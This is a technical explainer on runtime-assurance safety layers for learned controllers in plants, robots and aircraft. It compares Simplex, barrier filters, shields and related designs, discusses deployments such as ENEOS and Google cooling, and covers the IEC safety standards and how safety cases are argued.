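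This reasoning can be sound. If the layer in the one-variable example took over at 1.67, one bad command could take x only to 3, which is still recoverable. But the designer has to show that the gap between the two regions is large enough. Nesti and colleagues tested states on the edge of the certified region, varying the model's parameters by 5 percent, and the fallback recovered every one. That result supports the certified region, but the tests did not cover states one bad command beyond its edge.

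Timing was also tight. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip through the neural network took 3.976 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control cycle. A slower response would not necessarily be dangerous, because the layer can treat a missing command as a fault and switch to the fallback.

The rover has no Lyapunov function. Its safety layer measures the distance to obstacles with a laser scanner. As they get closer, it caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and finally stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop. The researchers set the distance for each step by experiment. The rover stopped without a collision when they drove it towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the layer triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle.

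Protection at the sides was weaker because the team shortened the safety distances there. Full distances would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. The team justified the change partly by the network's output limit of 1 metre per second. The guarantee then depends on the learned controller, and a simulated attack removed that limit by doubling the network's commands. The rover wove from side to side, and the layer slowed it several times, but it finished the course without a safety stop.

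The attack changed a setting that the researchers had provided for the purpose, so it did not test whether an intruder could break through the hypervisor. Three of the seven researchers declare equity in the company that makes CLARE. Sha describes an alternative in which the trusted subsystem runs on a dedicated programmable chip, where faults in the operating system cannot reach it.

### Relaxing the original assumptions

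Later designs keep the basic Simplex idea but drop some of its assumptions. In the classic design, the learned controller receives no feedback from the safety layer. Neural Simplex, which Phan and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds this feedback. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as limited communication that reduces unnecessary fallbacks. The learned controller can retrain after an intervention while the fallback controller runs the plant. The safety theorem still applies because it holds even if the learned controller changes during a run.

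Black-Box Simplex checks complete sequences of commands during operation, so engineers don't have to verify the fallback in advance. In the one-variable example at x = 4, the learned controller might propose u = 0, and an unverified backup controller might add sixteen commands of −1. The checker calculates that x would rise to 4.8 and then fall to 1.30 without leaving the safe set. It accepts u = 0 and stores the sixteen backup commands as an escape plan. If the next proposal fails the check, the layer carries out the stored plan.

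This requires an accurate model as well as a fast checker. If x were 4.85 after the first command, the error of 0.05 would grow to 0.92 over the next sixteen cycles, and the plan would end at about 2.2 instead of 1.30. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that such checks may miss their deadlines on small computers. When a check is late, the system can rely on a stored plan only if that plan is still valid.

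A physical failure can undermine any of these designs by changing the plant. If the actuator in the example lost half its strength, the recoverable set would shrink from 5 to 2.5, and a layer that still used 5 would act too late. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, proposes an architecture for physical and software failures that occur together.

### Several fallbacks on one robot

A single fallback may have to compromise between recovering from many states and recovering quickly. Jäger and colleagues let the decision module choose among several fallbacks, and tested this on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They analysed 24 settings of a standard path-following controller and kept two, one that drives at 1 metre per second and can recover from more states, and one that drives at 1.5 metres per second.

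For each fallback, the software computes separate recoverable sets for different ranges of path curvature. During operation, the layer estimates which curvatures lie ahead and accepts only states that are recoverable for all of them, so a robot on a straight path does not have to be prepared for a sharp bend. The analysis took about 100 minutes per fallback, but decisions during operation took an average of 0.028 milliseconds.

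The layer predicts where the learned controller's command would take the robot and accepts the command if at least one fallback could recover from there. If none could, it uses the last fallback that passed this check. It can switch to a faster fallback during the recovery, and it returns control to the learned controller once the robot is close to the path and pointing along it.

In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one 0.05-second cycle ahead was enough. The researchers reversed the steering commands for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per setup, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres. With both fallbacks available, the robot could drift 0.439 metres on average before the layer stepped in, compared with 0.406 or 0.392 metres when only one was available.

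The physical robot did much worse. These were its largest deviations on circular paths:

| Prediction | Wider-range fallback | Faster fallback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.50 seconds | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The model left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. Predicting further ahead made the layer intervene earlier, which left room for these effects. But the researchers chose the longer predictions by trial and error, and the proof does not cover the difference between the model and the robot.

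With a prediction of 0.50 seconds, each fallback was safe alone but the combination was not. The violations happened when the layer switched to the faster fallback during a recovery. Adding a verified fallback can therefore make a system less safe if the model behind the switching rule is wrong.

The final test used a neural network trained to drive by imitating a person. With a 0.60-second prediction, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path in three runs on an urban track. The layer intervened about once per run, excluding the start and end of the route. These results are encouraging, but three runs on one track provide little evidence about rare failures.

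### Letting the learned side try again

The classic Simplex design switches to the fallback when a command is dangerous. Synergistic Simplex first reports the broken limits to the learned controller and requests a new command. It checks the new command and applies the fallback if that one fails too.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the executed action always satisfies the safety constraints, because it is either a first or second proposal that passed the check or the fallback's action. A second try adds no risk under their assumption that the check never passes an unsafe action. On a real plant, the designer would need to set a deadline for the second proposal, because the plant's state keeps changing during the wait.

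The proof also assumes that a safe action is available at every step. This assumption holds only if the constraints require the next state to be recoverable, not just within the limits.

The researchers tested this part in a driving simulator. The car's perception software missed an obstacle ahead, the safety layer reported it, and the planner could then try to steer around it. The car completed 29 of 39 runs, or 74 percent. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the zone where the safety layer would brake.

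Synergistic Simplex also sends information in the riskier direction, from the learned side to the safety layer. The layer detects obstacles with a laser scanner and a simple geometric method, but it can't tell which lane they are in, so an earlier version braked hard for obstacles in the next lane. The new version uses a neural network's lane detection and releases the throttle for those obstacles instead of braking hard. In a separate simulation with an undetected obstacle in the next lane, neither version hit anything, and the car finished 7 of 10 runs with lane information and 1 of 10 without it.

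If the network misdetects the lanes, the layer may ignore an obstacle straight ahead. Bansal and colleagues assume correct lane detection in their experiments. They argue that a car with faulty lane detection is already unsafe because it may drift into oncoming traffic. Their guarantee covers only failures of obstacle detection.

Bansal and colleagues also calculate what happens if the network gets both the lanes and the obstacles wrong. Suppose the lane error alone causes a failure 20 percent of the time, and a missed obstacle causes one 90 percent of the time if nothing intervenes. The total risk is then 92 percent with no layer and 20 percent with a layer that ignores the network's lanes. If the lane error misleads the new layer half the time, the risk is 56 percent. They call the increase marginal, but its size depends on how often lane errors mislead the layer.

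The two errors could easily occur together, because in the experiment one neural network detected both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and laser data. The paper's definition of independence requires only that neither function feeds into the other, so it does not rule out a shared cause such as glare on the camera.

The equivalent in a plant would be a safety layer that ignored a high tank level because a neural network had classified the tank as out of service. A position switch on the tank's isolation valve could supply the same information without making the protection depend on the network.

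## How does the rule compare with safety filters, shields and other runtime assurance?

Simplex belongs to a family of designs called runtime assurance. Each design lets an unverified controller run a machine and overrides the controller when its commands would become unsafe. The designs differ in how the safety layer detects danger and what it sends instead, which the safety-dominance rule does not specify.

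*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) classifies designs by how they recognise a recoverable state and how they intervene. An explicit design stores a formula for the set of recoverable states, which engineers work out in advance. An implicit design instead simulates the fallback from the plant's current state during operation and checks that the simulated plant stays safe. Either kind can intervene by switching to the fallback or by using optimisation to adjust the proposed command as little as possible.

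The survey excludes reference governors, which change a controller's target rather than the command it issues. Rosenthal's distillation gate, which approved purity targets for conventional controllers, works much like a reference governor.

Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance if a simple controller would meet the requirements, or if engineers can exhaustively verify a complex one. The extra layer costs money, adds parts that can fail and gives attackers more targets.

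### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

The best-documented runtime assurance system in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began using on its F-16s in 2014 to stop pilots from flying into the ground. It is an implicit switching design, with the pilot as the unverified controller. The system predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

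In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor radioed for a recovery. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). *Auto GCAS*, a page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and says the system can prevent 98 percent of those. The F-35 has carried it since 2019, and the US Navy will begin fitting it to two of its jets, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week.

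The designers ranked preventing collisions third among the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off, or choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

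To decide what counts as interference, engineers ran a study in 1995 in which pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The engineers measured how much longer the pilots could have waited before a recovery would only just scrape the ground, and chose 1.5 seconds as the threshold. If the system waits until less time than that remains, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance.

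Auto GCAS is designed to let the pilot override it, which breaks the safety-dominance rule. That makes sense for a trained person who may have information the software lacks, but a learned controller should not be able to override its safety system.

The system also handles sensor failures differently from a typical plant trip. It must stay inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a false navigation signal could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. A tank's safety layer can instead close the inlet if it loses its level sensor.

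Auto GCAS has also influenced ideas about certification. Hobbs and colleagues describe F3269 as the first ASTM International standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. Its first version follows the Simplex architecture and places the burden of verification on the monitor, the switch and the fallback. The second version allows other kinds of filter.

F3269 also covers aircraft with several fallbacks, for example to avoid the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. One experimental design deals with the most serious threat first, as a pilot would, so it might climb away from the ground into a no-fly zone. A single layer covering both limits could search for a manoeuvre that respected them together, but it would cost more to build. Designers face the same choice when two neighbouring tanks have separate interlocks.

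### Barrier functions

A barrier filter limits how fast the plant can approach the edge of the recoverable set. It uses a function h(x) that is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Deep inside the set, h is large and the plant may move towards the edge quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall any further, so the plant cannot leave.

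The equations of many plants have the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes what the plant does by itself and g describes the effect of the command u. The condition then becomes

∇h(x) · ( f(x) + g(x)u ) + γh(x) ≥ 0

where ∇h lists how quickly h changes with each state variable. The filter knows the current state, so the only unknown is u, and the condition is a linear inequality. Given a proposal p, the filter executes the command that solves

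minimise ‖u − p‖² subject to the condition above and the actuator's limits

A barrier filter solves a quadratic program, a standard type of problem with reliable solvers. It projects the controller's proposed action onto the set of actions that satisfy the barrier condition.

Suppose the learned controller again sets the speed of a pump that fills the tank and responds at once. Let h be the remaining height, 3.00 minus the level, and let γ be 0.1 per second. The level may then rise each second by at most a tenth of the remaining height:

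| Level | Permitted rise per second | Highest pump speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.70 m | 0.030 m | 1 (no restriction) |
| 2.80 m | 0.020 m | 1 (no restriction) |
| 2.90 m | 0.010 m | 0.5 |
| 2.95 m | 0.005 m | 0.25 |
| 2.99 m | 0.001 m | 0.05 |

At 2.95 m, the filter cuts a proposed speed of 0.8 to 0.25 and leaves a proposed speed of 0.2 unchanged. If the controller keeps proposing full speed indefinitely, the level approaches 3.00 m but never reaches it. The pump slows gradually instead of stopping abruptly, as it would with a trip.

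The value of γ determines how early the filter acts. At 0.05, it starts slowing the pump at 2.60 m, while at 1 it does not act until 2.98 m and then slows the pump sharply. If the layer reads the level once a second, γ must not exceed 1, or the filter could permit a rise greater than the remaining height before the next reading.

All of this assumes that commands take effect immediately. Suppose the controller instead sets the flow through the inlet valve, and the valve carries out each command 5 seconds late. The valve has been fully open, the level has just reached 2.80 m, and the controller keeps asking for full flow. The filter reads the level every second and applies the same condition:

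| Time | Level | Flow the filter commands | Flow entering the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.800 m | 0.020 m/s | 0.020 m/s |
| 5 s | 2.900 m | 0.010 m/s | 0.020 m/s |
| 10 s | 2.980 m | 0.002 m/s | 0.010 m/s |
| 13 s | 3.004 m | 0 | 0.005 m/s |
| 18 s | 3.015 m | 0 | 0 |

The filter calculates the right command for a valve without a delay, and the tank overflows.

The remedy is to subtract the liquid that earlier commands will still let in:

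h = 3.00 − level − rise already on its way

With the valve fully open, a further 0.10 m of rise is already on its way. At a level of 2.80 m, h is therefore 0.10 and the filter limits the rise to 0.010 m per second. It starts closing the valve at 2.70 m, and the level never reaches 3.00 m. The guarantee holds again because each new command now changes h immediately. Modelling the delay reduces the range of unrestricted operation by 0.10 m.

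Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar problem for vehicles. If the command sets a spacecraft's acceleration and h is its distance from an obstacle, the command does not appear in the rate of change of h, so the filter has nothing to adjust. Including the speed solves this. For a maximum deceleration of 1, in suitable units, a spacecraft approaching at speed v from distance d can stop in time if

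h = 2d − v²

is not negative.

In both examples, h has to describe the recoverable set, and finding such a function is the hardest part of building a barrier filter. A poor choice of h may leave states in which no available command satisfies the condition. The quadratic program then has no solution, so Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller.

Barrier filters protect equipment from untrusted software at the Robotarium, a laboratory where outside users upload programs to control a group of small robots. The staff cannot verify every program, so a filter adjusts the robots' commands to prevent collisions while staying close to what the user requested. A suitable h is easy to find because the laboratory can use a simple model of how the robots move, but finding one for a chemical reactor would be much harder.

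### Filters that simulate a recovery

A backup filter needs a formula only for a small backup set, in which a simple controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. The filter simulates one cycle of the proposed command followed by the fallback. It accepts the command if the simulated plant stays within its limits and reaches the backup set within a fixed time, so the simulation also provides a recovery plan for each accepted command.

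For the tank, the backup set contains every level up to 3.00 m with the inlet shut. Suppose the valve is open at 2.88 m and the controller's next command is another second of full flow. In the simulation, the level rises to 2.90 m during that second and to 3.00 m while the valve closes, so the filter allows the command. From 2.89 m, the simulated level reaches 3.01 m, so the filter blocks the same command. The filter therefore enforces the edge of the recoverable set, 2.90 m, without anyone having to derive it.

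That saves little work for a tank but could save a lot for a batch reactor, where the temperature, coolant and unreacted material all affect one another.

A predictive filter searches for a recovery plan in each cycle instead of simulating a fixed fallback. In one example from Hobbs and colleagues, a spacecraft's state counts as recoverable if an optimiser can find a safe route to an orbit that needs no fuel to maintain. If a later search fails, the filter can follow the last plan it found, as Black-Box Simplex does.

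Simulating further ahead lets either filter identify more recoverable states, but takes more computation and gives model errors more time to grow. The software also checks the simulated path only at separate points, so the designer needs a margin to rule out violations between them.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses a neural network as the fallback, trained to bring the machine quickly into a small region where a verified linear controller takes over. The network needs no verification, because the filter counts a state as recoverable only if the machine safely reaches that region in a simulation with the network in control. A badly trained network would make the filter more restrictive, but not less safe.

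A second network then learns the task with the filter attached. The filter applies barrier conditions along the simulated recovery and changes the command only as much as needed to satisfy them. Yun and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the second network proposes, provided that the equations for the machine are exact, it starts in a recoverable state and decisions are frequent enough.

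They tested the method on a simulated drone with instructions to fly a vertical loop. The top of the loop was at 3.5 metres, above a safety ceiling of 3 metres, so the drone could not follow the whole loop safely. Each method had ten training runs, followed by 1,000 test flights per run:

| Method | Flights without a violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated recovery, learned fallback | 100% | 0.59 m |
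| Simulated recovery, hand-designed fallback | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Barrier filter with a formula | 100% | 3.71 m |
| No filter, large penalty for violations in training | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| No filter, small penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 m |

The learned fallback could recover from 84 percent of the relevant states, compared with 60 percent for the hand-designed one, so its filter could let the drone fly closer to the ceiling. The formula-based barrier filter did badly partly because its condition contained only the drone's thrust. Rotation affects height less directly, so the barrier filter could not use it to avoid the ceiling.

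The large penalty almost matched the filters' safety record, and its worst violation was only 4 millimetres. But it came with no guarantee for conditions outside the tests.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the theorem already guarantees them when the equations are exact. The simulations mainly confirm that the software works as intended. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot did much worse on real hardware than in simulation. Each decision in the drone test took 0.62 milliseconds, which would fit within a PLC's scan cycle, but the test used a data-centre graphics processor, which a PLC doesn't have.

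### Shields

A shield is a safety layer that software generates from a written requirement and a finite-state model. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). The requirement is usually in temporal logic, so it can cover sequences of events as well as limits.

For example, suppose a tank's owner wants to prevent overflows and also protect the pump's motor from rapid switching. Time advances in steps of 5 seconds, and the pump must run for at least three steps whenever it starts. With ○ meaning "at the next step", the requirements are

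□ ( level ≤ 3.0 ) and □ ( start → ○ run ∧ ○○ run )

The model rounds the level up to the next 0.1 m, which gives 31 values from 0 to 3.0. The pump can be stopped, or running with zero, one or two compulsory steps left, so there are 31 × 4 = 124 states. While the pump runs, the level can rise by up to 0.1 m per step, depending on how much liquid other equipment draws from the tank. The pump stops immediately on command.

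The software works backwards from the violations:

1. It removes the states at 3.0 m with compulsory steps left, because the pump has to keep running and the tank may overflow.
2. It removes the state at 2.9 m with two compulsory steps left, because this may lead to 3.0 m with one left.
3. It looks for further states in which every permitted command could lead to a removed state. There are none, so it stops.

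The shield then permits only commands that cannot lead to a removed state or an overflow. It blocks pump starts above 2.7 m, because a start at 2.8 m could bring the level to 2.9 m with two compulsory steps left. But a pump that has already completed its compulsory steps may keep running at 2.9 m, so the shield treats the same command differently depending on what happened earlier. A simple level trip would prevent the overflow, but it might stop the pump too soon for the motor.

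During operation, the shield only has to look up the current state in a table. It can either give the controller a list of permitted commands to choose from or replace a bad choice afterwards. Generating the table takes far more computation, because a plant with ten variables of 31 values each would have about 800 trillion states.

A basic shield also assumes that the model includes everything the plant might do. No model can do this if random disturbances have no upper limit, as in a normal distribution. Zhong and colleagues' Safe-visor architecture therefore guarantees a probability of meeting the requirement, rather than certainty. A safety advisor calculates the commands most likely to meet the requirement. A supervisor uses the plant's history to check whether the learned controller's command follows the safety rules, and sends the advisor's command to the plant if it doesn't.

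The probability must account for the difference between the real plant and its discrete model. An earlier version of Safe-visor left this out, so its guarantee could be checked only by experiment. The newer version includes the difference. The work of building the advisor still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so Zhong and colleagues also allow a simplified model with fewer variables.

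Some researchers use "shield" more loosely. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, generate a short program that imitates a neural network and is simple enough to verify. For a balancing pendulum, the program's command is −12.05 times the angle plus −5.87 times the angular speed. Verification software then finds a set of states that the pendulum never leaves under this program. The program takes over only if the network's command would lead outside that set.

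This is in effect a Simplex design with an automatically generated fallback. Across the test systems, the shield typically added no more than a few percent to the running time, and it never had to intervene in the pendulum simulations.

### Which design suits which plant?

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, tested four filters on one simulated task. A spacecraft had to approach another while obeying a speed limit that became stricter as it got closer. All four filters kept it safe, but their computing times differed:

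| How the filter recognises a recoverable state | Intervention | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Switching | 1.00 |
| Formula | Optimisation | 3.25 |
| Simulation | Switching | 11.31 |
| Simulation | Optimisation | 13.33 |

The simulations looked only 5 seconds ahead, and a slow industrial process would need much longer. The filter that combined simulation with switching also flipped rapidly back and forth between the two controllers. Dunlap and colleagues recommend a formula where engineers can find one, switching where computing power is scarce, and optimisation for real operation if the computer can handle it.

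The table below compares five designs for an industrial plant. The ratings for computing load and certification are rough judgements.

| | Plain trip | Simplex | Barrier filter | Predictive or backup filter | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | A measurement against a set point | Whether the fallback could still recover | How fast the plant approaches the edge | A simulated recovery | The command against a table for the current state |
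| When it intervenes | At the set point | Before the plant leaves the certified region | Gradually, as the edge gets closer | When it finds no safe recovery | When a command could make a violation unavoidable |
| Model needed | Worst-case rates and delays | The plant under the fallback | Plant equations and a suitable h | Equations accurate enough to simulate | A finite model of everything the plant might do |
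| Computing load in operation | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Low, after heavy work in advance |
| Guarantee | One limit, if the margin covers all delays | The limits, if the model and fallback are sound | The limits, if a suitable command always exists | The limits, if the simulation matches the plant | Limits and sequences, sometimes only with a stated probability |
| Ease of certification | Easiest | Moderate | Harder, because of the solver | Hardest, because a simulator is part of the protection | Moderate, if engineers can check the model and the table |

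A plain trip is the best choice when one measurement is enough to detect the danger and the plant has a safe resting state. Many tanks, pressure vessels and machines meet both conditions. Simplex suits processes that need active control to stay safe, such as a reactor that needs continuous cooling.

A barrier filter is worth the extra work if the learned controller often operates near a limit and small corrections would avoid expensive shutdowns. An example is a plant where several feed flows share one cooling system. Delays also have to be short or well understood.

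Predictive and backup filters suit processes whose safe limits depend on several changing quantities, such as a batch reactor with unreacted material. They need an accurate model and more computing power than most PLCs have. Shields suit sequencing problems, such as the order in which valves open or how long a motor must rest, because these have few states and clear rules.

An owner can also combine designs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a runtime layer with a monitor, a verified controller, and shielding or switching. Under this proposal, large pretrained models would not control the machine directly. The paper is a research agenda and gives no test results for the combined design.

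For most plants, a sensible combination is a filter that corrects the learned controller, with an independent trip behind it. The filter's limit has to be inside the trip's. If the tank's trip is at 2.88 m and the barrier filter is set to 3.00 m, a controller that keeps commanding full speed will set off the trip. If the filter is set to 2.85 m instead, it starts slowing the pump at 2.65 m, and the level never reaches the trip while the filter and pump are working.

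## How do plants, standards and laws treat the rule?

The best-documented plants that installed learned controllers kept their conventional protection. Standards call for control and protection to be independent, but both standards and EU law leave room for learned components inside the safety layer itself. Some safety engineers think this goes too far.

### A distillation column run by reinforcement learning

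ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in Yokkaichi, Japan. A distillation column purifies it by separating it from liquids with similar boiling points. Conventional controllers could not hold the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. A reinforcement-learned controller from the automation company Yokogawa now adjusts the valves.

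The controller took over in stages, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa. The companies trained the controller on a simulator and checked its behaviour against plant data. For the next six months it only recommended valve settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted. It then set the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. It has since been in routine use for more than four years.

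The plant's existing protections stayed in place. Yokogawa (2022) lists the interlocks and a control system that works with emergency shutdown devices. Engineers also put rule-based limits on the controller, and operators could stop it and return to conventional control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators called several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the controller, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

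Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller maintained the liquid level with 40 percent less steam than the plant had previously used under manual operation, over a year in which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. The companies themselves reported both the savings and the reliability record.

### Cooling Google's data centres

By 2018, Google was using neural networks to control the cooling in several data centres, as Gamble and Gao (2018) describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, the networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. Of the combinations that met a set of safety constraints, software in the cloud chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's local control system checked the instructions against its own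 constraints before carrying them out.

The local check is an action gate that does not rely on the cloud software's own check being correct. Another of the system's eight safety mechanisms discarded actions in which the AI had low confidence. That may improve the proposals, but a model's own confidence cannot replace the local check. If the AI violated a constraint, the system switched to a neutral state. Operators could also return control to conventional rules at any time.

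Google reported average energy savings of about 30 percent compared with past performance, up from 12 percent at launch. It had deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings somewhat.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been predictive control. Later trials in two commercial facilities did use reinforcement learning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by researchers from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, reports energy savings of about 9 and 13 percent compared with Trane's own controllers, which met the comfort limits about as often.

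### What these records can't show

The ENEOS record is good evidence that a learned controller can run real equipment for years, but much weaker evidence about rare accidents. By the 3/n rule, 840 hours without a dangerous failure show with 95 percent confidence only that such failures happen less than once every 280 hours (about 12 days). Four years without one would extend that interval to about 16 months, still far short of HSE's 11-year limit for an ordinary control system.

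Even four years is an overestimate, because the controller changed and, strictly, each version needs its own count. Yokogawa says that a new version started work in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown, and that plant staff were later refining the model again.

A record without accidents doesn't show how well the protections work. The learned controller may never have made a demand on them, or they may have prevented several accidents. The companies' accounts don't give the number of demands, which another owner would need to calculate a hazard rate.

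ENEOS also chose its task carefully. Operators had been adjusting the column every 15 minutes, so many mistakes would probably develop slowly enough for someone to notice. The same record would be less reassuring for a reaction that can run away in seconds.

### The rule as a safety case

Since operating experience is not enough, an owner needs an argument that the plant would be safe even with a bad controller. Engineers call this argument and its evidence a safety case. It divides a top claim about the plant into smaller claims that people can check. The University of York has published SACE, a process for writing safety cases for autonomous systems, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*.

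For the tank, the top claim could be:

*Whichever learned controller runs the pump, the chance of an overflow in any year is below 1 percent.*

The claim needs a stated context, including a maximum rise of 0.02 m per second and a valve that closes within 5 seconds. It also needs a budget. With the hardware from the earlier example, the ceiling of 0.00876 hazards a year uses almost 0.88 percentage points of the 1 percent, leaving about 0.12 for excessive sensor errors, design mistakes and everything else.

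Six smaller claims support the top claim:

| Claim | Evidence for the tank | After retraining the controller |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard analysis is complete enough | Analysis of component failures and unsafe commands, incident records, outside review | Reopen, because the controller may run the plant in conditions that the analysts did not consider |
| The fallback works from every state in which it may have to start | Timed valve closures, maximum inflow, calculation of the trip level | Keep, unless the new controller wears out the valve faster |
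| The layer follows its specification on time | Model checking, code review, worst-case execution time | Keep |
| Nothing can bypass the layer | Wiring inspection, a test with forbidden commands, a list of every route into the tank | Check that the installation did not change the layer or its connections |
| The sensors are accurate enough | Calibration and error limits at every level the tank can reach | Reopen if the evidence does not cover the new operating range |
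| The hardware is reliable enough | Failure data, proof tests | Keep if the calculation uses the ceiling; otherwise estimate the demand rate again |

The claim about hazards is the hardest to support, because the other five concern equipment that engineers can measure, inspect or test. It is also the one that retraining is most likely to undermine, as in the batch reactor, which had no limit on unreacted material.

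The owner can look for this problem with little effort by running the old and new controllers through the same scenarios in a simulator. The owner records the range of every measurement, including combinations such as temperature and unreacted material. If the new controller enters a region that the old one avoided, analysts need to examine that region before the update goes into the plant. Siemens says its orchestration layer also requires virtual commissioning, a trial on a simulated plant, for every model update.

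New network weights alone do not require a new safety proof, but a change to the plant may. Yokogawa cites as a benefit that the same ENEOS model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, although its later account describes a new version after the shutdown. Whichever version is used, the safety case needs a separate check on whether the modifications changed the flows, delays or hazards.

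The safety case also has to cover maintenance overrides. If the trip is off for 8 hours a month and there is one demand a week, about one demand every two years would arrive unprotected, which would exceed the 1 percent budget many times over. The case therefore has to include the handover to a conventional controller during an override.

### How much credit ordinary control gets

Two international standards set the framework for arguments like this one. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industries. The current main part of IEC 61511 dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017, according to the catalogue of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2026).

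IEC 61511 limits how much protection an owner can claim from the ordinary control system. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, explains that the maximum credit is a risk reduction factor of 10. The control system can also count at most twice in one accident scenario, and the two items must be independent of each other. If a control-system failure starts the scenario, that failure counts as one of the two, so the owner can claim credit for only one control-system safeguard.

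Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous mistake once a year, and the safety instrumented system fails on one demand in 100. An accident would then happen about once in 100 years. An interlock in the ordinary control system could reduce that to once in 1,000 years, but only if it is independent of the learned controller. If both run on the same processor, one fault could cause the mistake and disable the interlock, so the owner can claim only the rate of once in 100 years. A standby processor does not solve this, and Kenexis warns that hot standby, where a second processor is ready to take over from the first, is not the same as redundancy.

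This limit matters for designs like the one at ENEOS, where some of the interlocks are part of the ordinary control system. Under IEC 61511, a plant could claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for such interlocks, even if they had never failed. Any larger reduction would need another safeguard, such as a separate shutdown system.

The standard does not require an owner to buy control and safety equipment from different companies. According to the 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, control and safety systems that share neither vendor nor equipment often have different design teams, which gives some protection against shared mistakes. With a single vendor, designers usually have to build in that diversity deliberately. One person or team is also more likely to engineer and maintain both systems, so the association recommends separate teams, documents and procedures. For a learned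 controller, the people who retrain the network should therefore not also maintain the safety layer.

Independence has to extend to utilities as well. HSE counts everything a safety function needs, including utilities, as part of the safety system. If the tank's inlet valve needs compressed air to close, the air supply is part of that system. A learned energy optimiser that turned down the plant's air compressor could disable the trip without sending a command to the tank.

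### Standards for AI in and beside safety functions

The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, before the current wave of machine learning. IEC registered the final text of the third edition's hardware part for formal approval in May 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the edition's expected publication date.

A draft of the new general requirements, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), deals with AI by dividing software into three "technology classes". Roughly, engineers can develop and check class I software with existing functional safety methods, class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are yet known for class III. The draft applies to class I as it stands, and to class II only in combination with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. Its software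 rules do not cover class III, although owners can still use integrity levels for the hardware that runs such software.

The draft would also require hazard analysts to consider malicious actions, and it sets minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate and assess a safety system. Both changes suit a plant with a learned controller, since an attacker might manipulate the controller without touching the safety layer. The text may still change before publication.

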